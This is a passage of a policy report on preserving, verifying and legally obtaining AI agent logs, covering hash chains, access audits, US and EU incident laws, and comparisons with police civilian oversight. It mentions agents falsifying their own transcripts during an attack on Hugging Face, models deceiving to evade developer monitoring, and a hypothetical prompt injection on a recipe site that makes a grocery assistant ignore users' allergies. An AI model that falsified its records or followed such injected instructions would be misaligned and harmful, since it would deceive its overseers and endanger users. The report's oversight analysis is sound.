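Both companies' holds depend heavily on safety filters, which look for misuse and may never flag an agent that pays the wrong supplier every week. Someone outside the company therefore needs a way to start a hold, and US law provides several. A company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve the relevant records. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a court penalise a company that carelessly loses electronic evidence, but the harshest penalties require an intent to deprive the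 other side of it. A judge can also order a hold, and in 2025 one ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

Section 2703(f) of Title 18 of the US Code gives government investigators a faster method. Without going to court first, they can tell a provider of communication or remote computing services to preserve the records it already has. The provider must keep them for 90 days, and the investigators can renew the request for another 90. The investigators still need separate legal authority to read the records.

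An AI oversight body could use a similar power. Holding logs intrudes on privacy much less than reading them, so a hold is easier to justify on thin evidence. Speed matters most when the victim doesn't know whose agent caused the harm, as was the case for Hugging Face when it published its disclosure. The body could send several developers a description of the attack and its dates, and each could freeze any matching logs. Normal deletion would resume if nobody made a valid demand to read the logs within a fixed period.

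The hold should cover transcripts, change records and the tool details that investigators need. It should also preserve the exact model version and settings, because nobody can re-run the incident without them. Ezell and colleagues also suggest longer default retention for agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions. This seems sensible, because a hold cannot protect logs that expire before anyone notices the problem.

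Police body-camera footage raises the same difficulty. Under California's Penal Code, police forces should consider keeping ordinary footage for at least 60 days, and footage of arrests, uses of force or incidents that led to a complaint for at least two years. If an officer files an encounter as routine, a complaint made within 60 days can save the recording, but a later one may come after it has been deleted.

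### How a hash chain works

Even if a record survives, someone may have edited it, which a hash chain can detect. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single digit gives a completely different one. The documentation for OpenIntent, software for AI agents, explains that each hash in a chain is calculated from the entry's own text and the previous entry's hash.

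Suppose a customer-service agent handles a refund and its log has three entries. The four-character hashes here are invented, and real ones are much longer.

1. "10:01, customer asks for a £40 refund." The program calculates a hash from this text and gets 7c1a.
2. "10:02, agent refunds £400." The program combines this text with 7c1a and gets e05b.
3. "10:03, agent confirms the refund." The program combines this text with e05b and gets 92d4.

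Later, an employee who wants to hide the error changes £400 to £40 in the second entry. An auditor who recalculates that entry's hash gets 3f88 instead of the stored e05b, which reveals the edit. The employee could replace the stored hash with 3f88, but the third entry's hash depends on the second's, so the auditor would then get b617 there instead of 92d4. To hide the edit, the employee has to recalculate every later hash as well.

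| Entry | Original hash | Hash after the edit and full recalculation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7c1a | 7c1a |
| 2 | e05b | 3f88 |
| 3 | 92d4 | b617 |

A program can recompute the hashes quickly, even for millions of entries. The new chain is internally consistent, so an auditor who sees only the company's copy can't tell that it is new. But the employee can't make the last hash come out as 92d4 again. If a customer or regulator received 92d4 at 10:04, comparing it with the new last hash, b617, will reveal the change. If the company holds the only copy of 92d4, it can overwrite that copy.

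For this reason, someone other than the record holder must keep the latest hash and must receive new ones often. A company that sends a hash only at midnight can rewrite the whole day's log at 11 p.m. The outsider does not have to read any conversations, though a short, predictable entry can be guessed from its hash unless random data is mixed in first. The company can also continue scheduled deletion. If it deletes the text of the second entry but keeps its hash, an auditor can still check the third and see that a second entry existed.

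One outside copy may not be enough, because a dishonest company could show one version of the log to its customer and another to a regulator. The conference presentation *The Architecture of Accountability* (2026) describes independent "witnesses" who check for this. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda points out that users who rely on one trusted operator also have to trust whoever controls it in future. An AI company may change owners during an investigation.

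### False entries and missing ones

A hash chain protects log entries whether or not they are true. Agents in the Hugging Face case falsified some of their transcripts as they worked, so a chain would have preserved the false entries. Kainan and Hershman, who propose signed logs for coding agents, acknowledge that a valid signature does not prove that a record is true or complete. Their signed wrapper also does not prevent deletion.

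The best remedy is probably to collect evidence in more than one place. Kainan and Hershman would keep the logs where the agent cannot access them. They also describe a proxy, a program that records what passes between the agent and its tools, whether or not the harness reports it. They have published a design but no results from using it, though the principle is familiar from accounting. In the refund example, the bank's records would show a payment of £400 whatever the agent's log contained.

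A proxy also has to be switched on, and the company under investigation may decide whether it is. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI systems in use and finds that the basic technology for fifteen is already in commercial production, but it counts them as ready only by assuming that the company running the system cooperates.

The police have had this problem with body cameras, which officers can usually turn on and off. In 2016, Barak Ariel and colleagues compared results from ten randomised trials. In the trials where officers followed the recording rules, use of force was 37% lower with cameras than without. In the trials where officers used discretion both with and without cameras, it was 71% higher with cameras. Each group contained only three or four trials, and the trials did not randomly assign forces to follow the rules, so the difference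 may have other causes. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a recording system works well when the people under scrutiny decide what to record.

A business customer that runs its own harness has much the same discretion. It could leave a risky tool unlogged, and checking the hashes would not reveal the omission because no entry ever existed. A partial fix would be to make the logger write an entry every minute, even when nothing happens, so that a gap shows when someone turned it off.

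### Who has read the logs?

People with access to sensitive logs can abuse that access, whether they work for the company or an oversight body. The usual safeguard is another log, which records who read what and why. US police forces have tried this on a large scale with automated licence plate readers, roadside cameras that let officers look up where a car has been. Flock Safety, a major supplier, requires a reason for every search and stores that reason permanently in the audit trail of each agency whose cameras the search covered.

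Many of the reasons recorded for searches are useless. In the Wisconsin Examiner's *Waukesha Sheriff’s Flock Cameras Raise Questions* (2025), Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, describes an audit of 11.4 million searches over six months. About 14.5% had only the word "investigation" as the reason, and 22,743 had only dots. Staff at one Wisconsin sheriff's department ran more than 6,700 searches with only "investigation" or a variant as the reason, and 806 with only the letter "f". The newspaper could not match searches to cases because the case-number column was blank in the data it obtained. The department had audited its own use and had never disciplined or retrained anyone over it.

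Stricter forms have not solved the problem. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, reports that a Flock tool meant to block improper searches accepted "hehehe" as a reason. Flock later replaced the text box with a menu, which let officers pick an acceptable reason even if it was inaccurate.

Self-audits can also miss most of the abuse. In Tiburon, California, the local newspaper The Ark found 16,029 potentially illegal searches by 41 outside agencies in six months, according to Local News Matters. That was 18 more agencies than the police had disclosed after auditing the same period. The keywords the police used would have missed nearly 97% of those searches.

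The logs revealed misuse once somebody examined them properly. The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) lists 197 incidents, many of which came to light through audits. In Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, a reporter's enquiry led the sheriff's office to find that a deputy had looked up his former fiancée's number plate thousands of times over several years. The institute is not neutral, as it is suing two cities over their cameras, but in many of these cases police departments confirmed the misuse and punished the officers.

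Anthropic's Access Transparency scheme has some of the same weaknesses. When an employee views an enrolled customer's content, the customer receives an entry with the time, the employee's team, the message's identifier and a reason code. Only two of the four codes cover viewing, one for a safety or usage-policy investigation and one for an incident that affects the customer. A customer learns little more from "safety review" than an auditor of police searches learns from "investigation". Google Cloud's equivalent can include a case number that an auditor can check.

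Anthropic also withholds the employee's identity. This protects staff, but a customer cannot tell whether twenty views came from twenty reviewers or from one person who kept returning to the same account. Repeated searches by one person gave the Louisiana deputy away. A fixed pseudonym for each reviewer would reveal such a pattern without naming anyone.

Anthropic is testing an append-only, signed version of the access log that customers can verify on their own systems. This part of the scheme improves on a police self-audit because Anthropic does not hold the only evidence. But the scheme excludes consumer plans, Claude's enterprise chat product and models bought through Amazon Bedrock, so most people who talk to Claude will not learn from the log if an employee reads their conversation.

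An oversight body should log its own staff's reading in the same way, with a case number and a pseudonym for every access. Someone independent of both the body and the AI company should then promptly compare a random sample of entries with the case files. Anthropic keeps the feed containing its access entries for six years but deletes most of the conversations after 30 days. An auditor who arrives in the second month could confirm that a case existed, but could not judge whether the reviewer had needed to read a conversation that has since been deleted.

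## Who can already demand these records by law?

An AI incident law can impose three duties that are easy to confuse. A duty to report makes a company tell an authority that something happened, which it can do without showing anyone a transcript. A duty to produce makes it hand over particular records, such as transcripts, when the authority asks. A duty to admit inspectors makes it let officials look for themselves, on its premises or through its systems.

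California's new AI law imposes the duty to report and very little else, and New York's will do the same from January 2027. The EU has all three, though some of the most useful parts have not yet taken effect. Older American laws can compel the disclosure of transcripts, but only for particular purposes, such as consumer protection or a lawsuit.

### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

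The law counts only four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs), or theft or alteration of them, if someone dies or is injured as a result
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
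- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to elicit it

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face did not trigger mandatory reporting under this law. The attack was serious, but nobody was hurt. A lawyer might still argue that the deception category applies, because some agents falsified their transcripts during a test meant to measure hacking. But the developer is the first to judge this, using evidence that nobody else has.

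When a developer reports an incident, it must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the model was in internal use. The reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces in full, gives Cal OES no power to ask for the logs behind that statement. Members of the public can also report incidents, through the confidential portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Cal OES must review developers' reports but doesn't have to review the public's.

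Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to McGuireWoods (2025). A California Legislature analysis lists late changes to the bill that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and made companies' risk assessments of internally used models confidential.

The public will see almost none of this information because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Instead, the office sends the governor and legislators an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. The first is due on 1 January 2027 under Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code. The summary may contain little, since few companies train models this large and the definition is so narrow.

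### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act defines a critical safety incident the same way California's law does, so it would probably not cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face either.

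The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires a developer to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that the incident occurred. The 72 hours run from that point even if the developer hasn't finished its internal inquiry.

That office could eventually ask for more than a short statement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking and enforcement authority as broad, and the Act allows the office to consider requiring further information after a critical incident. A rule requiring developers to submit or preserve the relevant transcripts might fit within this power. Until the office adopts such a rule, New York requires much the same report as California, but on a shorter deadline.

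The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. But the penalty clause covers only "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller frontier developer that concealed an incident would break the law without facing this penalty. The reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law. The first annual summary is due in 2028.

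Both states let developers redact the safety documents they must publish. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted information for five years. This helps preserve evidence, but neither law sets out a procedure for an official to inspect the full version and decide whether the redaction was necessary.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act treats models and systems separately. A model is the trained network, and a system is the product people use, such as a chatbot or hiring tool. The Act applies to companies outside the EU if they put either on the EU market, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

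Article 55 of the Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, belongs in this category. The developer must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, including two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days for other serious harm to health.

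The European definition of a serious incident is far wider than California's. It includes serious harm to one person's health, serious damage to property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. An agent that put one person in hospital could therefore cause an incident that is reportable under EU law but not under California law.

The Commission can also demand records under Article 91, which lets it ask a developer for any information it needs to assess compliance. This seems broad enough to include transcripts, although the article does not mention them. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. According to a 2026 implementing regulation on EUR-Lex, it may appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Refusing or giving misleading answers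 can cost a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office but cannot demand anything from a company directly. The panel can alert the office to a dangerous model, and it can ask the Commission to request information the panel needs, though the Commission may decline.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the national authority, normally within 15 days. Before reporting an incident, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. Article 21 requires the provider to give the authority access to automatically generated logs that the provider controls, if the authority gives reasons for its request. This is the most explicit right to logs in any of these laws, but the obligations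 for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest.

In July 2026 the EU also centralised some of this supervision through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). When the same company makes both the model and the system built on it, the AI Office alone now supervises the system, with some exceptions. Orrick explains that the office will receive these providers' serious-incident reports, and that the amendment clarifies its powers to carry out remote and on-site inspections. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a provider that keeps breaking the rules may have to pay up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of the breach.

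A company that builds an agent on somebody else's model usually stays under national supervision. Under *Article 75*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the AI Office has exclusive authority over an organisation using such a system only if that organisation is also its provider.

| | EU: models with systemic risk | EU: high-risk systems | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
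| Status | Duties in force; Commission can enforce them since August 2026 | From December 2027 or August 2028 | In force | From 1 January 2027 |
| What triggers a report | Serious incident, including serious harm to one person | Same definition | Critical safety incident, one of four narrow types | Same as California |
| Deadline | Without undue delay | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the widest harms | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
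| Recipient | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | National authority, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Power to demand more | Information requests and evaluations of the model | Logs on a reasoned request; inspections | None in the reporting section | Possible through future rules |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Depends on the breach and the supervisor | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
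| What the public sees | No general duty to publish incident reports | Same | Anonymised yearly summary | Anonymised yearly summary |

### General powers in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can already issue a civil investigative demand, a type of administrative subpoena, for documents, written answers or testimony. A company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw the demand before the matter reaches a court.

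In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). These demands probably cover more internal company files than any provision of SB 53 does.

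The FTC looks for unfair or deceptive practices, but an agent can cause a serious accident without its developer having misled anybody, and investigating it may require records that have nothing to do with consumer protection. The law generally keeps what companies give the FTC confidential, so the public may learn about an incident only if the FTC brings a case or publishes a settlement.

State attorneys general have similar powers under their own laws. California's can issue investigative subpoenas under section 11181 of the Government Code, and could use them to seek transcripts that SB 53 does not require a company to send to the Office of Emergency Services. That office can pass a company's incident report to other state agencies, and even a one-paragraph report might be enough to show the attorney general what to ask for.

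Congressional committees can subpoena records for their legislative work, and trade secrecy gives a company no automatic right to refuse. Committees can also publish what they learn, which most other investigators cannot do freely. A senator acting alone has no subpoena power, so OpenAI could lawfully have ignored Blumenthal's letter about the Hugging Face investigation.

Someone who sues an AI company can demand its records through discovery, the stage at which each side must give the other evidence. The New York Times has sought ChatGPT logs this way in its copyright suit against OpenAI. A court can also order a company outside the lawsuit to produce records, and can allow an early subpoena to identify an unknown defendant. A victim in Hugging Face's position could in principle use such a subpoena to find out whose agents attacked it. Judges limit discovery to what is relevant and proportionate,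 and often forbid the parties from publishing what they receive.

Police generally need a warrant to obtain the content of people's communications from an online service. To get one, they must persuade a judge that the records probably contain evidence of a crime. The legal requirements for basic account details are lower. Courts haven't settled how the federal law on stored communications applies to every kind of AI product. However they settle it, police need a suspected crime to investigate, and a malfunction may not involve one.

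These powers leave a gap. If an agent causes serious harm that involves no crime, deceptive practice or lawsuit and falls outside the narrow definition in SB 53, there may be no American official with both a reason to request the transcripts and the power to get them. Congressional committees could look into occasional cases, but they are hardly equipped to investigate every accident.

### What would the proposals add?

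The FRONTIER Act would give outsiders much more. Its lead sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, announced it with four colleagues in the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action since the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July. A separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), came a month earlier.

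The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) starts from California's list of incidents but would cover unauthorised access to model weights and a developer's loss of control of a model even if no one is killed or injured. The Hugging Face attack might well have qualified as a loss of control. Developers would have 72 hours to report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could issue regulations requiring more details.

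The bill's access rules depend on a company's size:

| Developer, measured over three years | Who examines it | What they can read |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer of any size | Nobody routinely; it must report incidents | Not applicable |
| Large: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | An auditor, every year | All records reasonably necessary for the audit, without redactions |
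| Very large: revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Also a licensed verification organisation, which reports at least every six months | The same kind of access, for continuing assessment |

After an incident, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment of a very large developer. The Under Secretary and the US attorney general could also see the verification organisation's full report and its supporting materials. Officials could therefore get transcripts indirectly, by asking for whatever the verifier had used. This would work badly if the verifier had read the transcripts on the company's premises and left without copies. The bill requires a company's security rules for verifiers to be "narrowly tailored", but it expressly lets companies stop ordinary auditors from taking notes.

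The bill's procedure for disputed redactions is better than anything in the voluntary agreements. If the attorney general, or a participating state attorney general, thinks a company has removed too much from the public version of an assessment, the Under Secretary must review the redaction within 30 days and may read the original, so someone outside the company would judge its claim of secrecy. Such a review would have been valuable when Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR's report might not have counted as an assessment under the bill.

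According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would also stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for incident reporting, auditing or transparency about catastrophic risk, and it targets laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. New York might lose its power to require post-incident information before ever using that power.

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. Companies could no longer choose to have no embedded evaluators. The evaluators' ability to investigate an incident properly would still depend on the details that caused trouble in 2026, especially who chooses the evaluators and who decides on redactions.

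The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, has argued for statutory access to incident data. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators enforceable access to the evidence on which a decision to halt a system would rest. Perez, a law professor, examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven had binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully specified what evidence to preserve when someone stops one. An official who could halt an agent but not read its transcript would have to rely on the developer's account of whether and why halting was necessary.

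### The objections

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The worry is that leading companies will help write rules that only they can afford to follow. That worry deserves to be taken seriously when the chief executive of a leading AI company drafts the plan.

So far, though, the history of the state laws suggests that companies have more often wanted weaker rules. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that California's SB 53 changed significantly "at the behest of the wealthy and powerful AI developers". New York's governor then proposed replacing the RAISE Act with a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53, and legislators had to negotiate stronger provisions back in. Weakening the law would be an unlikely way for large developers to burden smaller rivals. The better-documented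 danger here is that companies capture the process by weakening the rules. A law with a broad reporting duty but no right to records would be vulnerable to this, because regulators would know only what companies chose to tell them.

Smaller firms complain about compliance costs, but the existing laws mostly spare them. SB 53 includes a finding that lawmakers should not burden smaller companies behind the frontier, and a start-up that uses another company's model is not a frontier developer. A small company that did train a model above the threshold would have to publish a basic transparency report with each new or substantially modified model and report any critical safety incident. Both states reserve the heavier duties, such as publishing a full safety framework, for large developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, annual audits would begin only after a company had spent $1 billion on AI in three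 years, and a company that size can afford an auditor.

These size-based exemptions make more sense for routine duties than for incident investigations, because a small business that runs an agent may hold the only record of its tool calls. Auditing that business every year would be unreasonable, but asking it to preserve and produce a few transcripts after a serious accident is much less of a burden.

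Developers also object that access exposes trade secrets and private information. Goyal and colleagues partly answer this objection by testing when auditors need to see inside a model. They trained small networks, called probes, to do three audit tasks with varying access, data and computing power. For measuring how differently a classifier treated two groups, extra data and computing power helped more than seeing inside the classifier. Internal access was decisive when a developer might have replaced the real response with a false one. To detect lies by large language models, the auditors needed some internal access, but most of the benefit came from the first layer they could see.

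A law could therefore grant different access for different questions, and sometimes let a company provide more data instead of more access to its model. But the experiments did not cover logs, and this exchange would rarely work for investigating an incident. An investigator can send a model thousands of new queries and still not discover what an agent read on a particular website on a particular day.

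Governments may also lack the technical staff to understand the records they receive. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving much of this work to private auditors with deep access to non-public information, under a body that sets standards and can revoke their accreditation. Companies could publish redacted reports, while their boards and, in some cases, regulators received the full versions. Several of the contributors work for organisations that already evaluate AI companies, including METR, Transluce and Apollo Research, and could benefit from such a system, but the shortage of expertise is real. Auditors can help a regulator interpret records while the regulator keeps its own right to obtain them.

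### One incident in California and Germany

Suppose that in March 2027 a large San Francisco developer sells a personal assistant that plans meals and orders groceries. The assistant is built on the developer's most powerful model. Someone hides an instruction on a popular recipe site, and it makes the assistant ignore users' allergies. A woman in Fresno and a man in Leipzig have severe reactions to the food it orders. Both need hospital treatment and survive.

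The developer probably has to report the incident to the AI Office in Brussels, because serious harm to a person's health counts as a serious incident and the model is large enough to fall under Article 55. If the developer has signed the code of practice, it has 15 days to do so. It should also inform the German authorities where appropriate.

The developer may not have to report the incident to California, where it is based. Two injuries are far below SB 53's threshold of fifty, and the developer can argue that it never lost control of the model, which only followed a malicious instruction. SB 53 does not define loss of control, so the state might disagree if it knew about the incident. The woman could report it through the public portal, but she would first have to work out that the agent was at fault, and the state could decide not to review her report.

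| Who | Can they obtain the transcripts? |
|---|---|
| AI Office | Yes, through an information request, and it may be able to inspect |
| German market surveillance authority | Not directly from this developer under the AI Act; it can ask the Commission to act |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 gives it no power to demand them |
| California's attorney general and the FTC | Yes, if the investigation falls within their powers |
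| Police in California | Yes, with a warrant, since whoever planted the instruction may have committed a crime |
| German prosecutors | Probably, through international cooperation or possibly the EU's new rules on electronic evidence |
| The two injured users | Their own personal data on request; more through a court |
| Researchers, journalists and outside evaluators | No general right |
| The EU's scientific panel | No direct right; it can ask the Commission to request information |

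The German authority's position follows from the division of powers. The AI Office supervises the agent because one company made both the agent and the model. Under Article 88 (reproduced in *EU AI Act*, compliance-ai-h.pages.dev), the Commission alone can also enforce the duties on general-purpose models, although national authorities can ask it to do so when they need help.

The injured users have stronger rights than the journalists, but those rights are limited. EU data protection law and California's privacy law let the two users request the personal data the company holds about them, which should include much of their conversations. This data might show what the agent ordered but not the hidden instruction or the safety filters' results. They would probably have to sue to get those. The woman could use discovery. The man might benefit from the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which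 applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and lets courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant presents a plausible case. He could also ask an American court to order disclosure for use in a German lawsuit. In both countries, the developer might already have deleted the logs if nobody had told it to keep them.

The answers change if a German supermarket built the agent and rented the model from its developer. The AI Office would no longer have exclusive supervision of the agent, and the supermarket would not be a frontier developer under California's law. The supermarket would hold the tool calls and the order history, while the developer or a cloud provider would hold the prompts. The developer would still have to report a serious incident to the AI Office if it knew that its model was involved, but the supermarket might be the only company that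 knew about the two people in hospital.

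## What has civilian oversight of the police achieved, and how far does the comparison hold?

Most legal rights to AI records are so new that nobody can say how well they work. Civilian oversight of the police, meaning continuing review of a force by people outside it, is much older. American cities have tried versions of it for more than a century, and researchers have measured some of the results.

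### A century of attempts

*The Impact of Civilian Investigative Agency Resources* (Fairley, 2024) reports that by 1913, Chicago had four investigators from outside its police department who handled hundreds of misconduct cases a year. Other cities left this work to senior officers. *The Evolution and Growth of Civilian Oversight* (Vitoroulis, McEllhiney and Perez, 2021) describes a committee that the Los Angeles Bar Association set up in 1928 to record complaints, but the committee had no authority to act on them.

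Washington, D.C., created what historians usually count as the first formal civilian review board in 1948. Its three members could consider only complaints that the police chief referred to them. In sixteen years, they reviewed 54 cases and sent eight back to the chief for action. The board had much the same weakness as the 2026 investigation at OpenAI, because in both cases the organisation under scrutiny chose what the outsiders saw. The city abolished the board in 1995, during a fiscal crisis, with a backlog it couldn't manage.

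Later boards had larger roles, partly because of the civil rights movement, according to a draft report by the California RIPA Board (2025), which advises the state on racial profiling. In 1973, Berkeley set up the first civilian agency with explicit authority to investigate complaints itself. San Francisco went further in 1982 and took complaint investigations away from the police department altogether. Vitoroulis and colleagues report about 100 oversight agencies in the United States in 2005, 144 in 2016 and 166 in late 2019.

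### What the agencies do

Most American agencies follow one of three models, though many newer agencies combine them. Ontario, in Canada, developed a fourth, the only one without even a rough counterpart in AI.

| Model | What it does | Example | Closest AI counterpart so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Professional staff investigate complaints separately from the police | Office of Police Complaints, Washington, D.C. (1998) | METR and Redwood's inquiry at OpenAI |
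| Review | Civilians, often volunteers, check investigations that the police have finished | Police Review & Advisory Board, Cambridge, Massachusetts (1984) | METR's review of Anthropic's risk report |
| Auditor or monitor | Staff look for patterns across many cases, and in policy and training | Inspector General for the Los Angeles police (1995) | METR's spring survey of four companies |
| Critical incident agency | Staff open a criminal investigation whenever police cause a death or serious injury | Special Investigations Unit, Ontario (1990) | None |

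A review board is cheap because volunteers can do much of the work, but it starts from a file that the police compiled. If the internal investigator never interviewed a witness, the board may be able to point out the gap but not fill it. Investigative agencies can interview witnesses themselves, but they need full-time professionals and cost the most. Auditors can notice patterns, such as forty similar complaints about one unit, that someone handling complaints one at a time might miss.

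Nearly all these bodies can only advise. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Civilian Oversight* cites a study of the 50 largest American police agencies, which found that only six of their oversight bodies had any disciplinary authority. It also cites a survey in which 78% of oversight agencies said police leaders listened carefully to their recommendations, but only 46% believed they frequently acted on them.

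### Ontario's automatic investigations

Ontario created the Special Investigations Unit after fatal police shootings in 1988 caused public concern about race relations. A government task force had recommended an independent body whose director could bring criminal charges. The unit has a civilian director and employs no serving police officers as investigators. It must investigate whenever an officer causes a death or serious injury, even if nobody files a complaint.

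Rosenthal (2020), in *Independent Critical Incident Investigation Agencies*, reports that the province underfunded the unit at first and that many officers did not cooperate with it. In 1995 a provincial commission found both problems still unsolved. The unit received more money, and officers were required to cooperate, only after another report in 1998. Ten years later, the provincial ombudsman, a former director of the unit, criticised its pro-police culture and ineffective investigative techniques. Rosenthal thinks controversy over the unit's competence largely explains why no other province copied it until Alberta did in 2008.

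The idea eventually spread. Rosenthal, who once ran British Columbia's agency, counts fifteen such agencies worldwide, including six in Canada and others in Northern Ireland, Jamaica and South Africa. Chicago's agency has the legal authority to open criminal investigations of this kind but lacks the resources, so it mostly handles disciplinary cases.

The automatic trigger may be the most useful part of the Ontario model for AI. With one, METR's investigation at OpenAI would have started because of what happened, without needing an invitation or an allegation of wrongdoing. British Columbia's agency must investigate a death or serious injury whether or not anyone alleges misconduct.

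A trigger based on injury would still not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which physically hurt nobody. Ontario had a similar problem with officers who fired at someone and missed. In 2017 an official review recommended that police notify the unit about those shootings too. An AI law could also require reports of near misses, though someone would have to decide which were serious enough to report, since agents constantly make small mistakes.

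### Do boards change how police behave?

The largest study to find no effect is "Handcuffed", a chapter in Krishnamurthy's Duke University dissertation, *The Democratic Deficit in American Policing* (2023). It covers about 240 American cities with more than 100,000 residents, using arrest records from 1980 to 2020 and data on police killings from 2000 onward.

Krishnamurthy compared each city that created a board with up to twenty cities that had not created one by then, giving more weight to cities with similar populations, police budgets and numbers of officers. The estimated effect is the change in the city with the new board minus the change in the comparison cities. If police killings fell by one a year in both, the estimated effect is zero.

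In the five years after a city created a board, Krishnamurthy found:

- no detectable reduction in police killings, with estimates slightly above zero in four of the five years
- about 9% fewer arrests for minor offences such as disorderly conduct, a difference small enough to be chance
- a drop of nearly 120 minor-offence arrests per 100,000 Black residents in the first year, which had disappeared by the second
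- no detectable change in the share of homicides that police solved.

Krishnamurthy blames the boards' weakness, since only about one in ten could discipline an officer. In St. Louis, for example, police shot 53 people in roughly six years, killing 27. The civilian board reviewed none of those cases, so it is unlikely to have had much effect on shootings.

But the study included too few stronger boards to test whether they do better. It could also have missed a modest effect on killings. The cities averaged 1.39 police killings a year, so a board that prevented one in five would save a life about every three and a half years in an average city. An effect of that size would be worthwhile but hard to detect in such data.

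Other researchers have found better results for boards with more authority. Ali and Pirog (2019), in *Social Accountability and Institutional Change*, found in a survey of oversight agencies that racial disparities in policing fell more when an agency had broader authority. According to the Council on Criminal Justice, the survey covered 80 jurisdictions, and the disparities were in arrests for disorderly conduct and in killings by police. UMBC's *Studying Citizen Oversight of Police*, a summary of Ali's research, reports that agencies that investigate complaints and can recommend discipline were associated with smaller disparities in both, while monitoring agencies were associated with smaller disparities only in the arrests. The benefits also depended on local government continuing to provide staff and money.

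These findings could be consistent with Krishnamurthy's. If nine boards in ten are weak, a few effective ones might barely change the average. However, the research on stronger boards is seriously flawed because it did not properly account for other changes in policing over the same years. Albuquerque, Cleveland and New Orleans, for example, created or strengthened oversight after the federal government investigated their police. Those investigations also led to other reforms, so it is hard to tell which changes helped.

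*Examining the Accountability-Performance Link* (Ali and Nicholson-Crotty, 2020) found that oversight with broad authority was associated with less violent crime and fewer killings of police officers, while oversight with narrow authority was associated with more violent crime. A weak advisory board seems unlikely to cause violent crime. More likely, cities that create weak boards differ from other cities in some way that also affects crime.

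### The trouble with scandals

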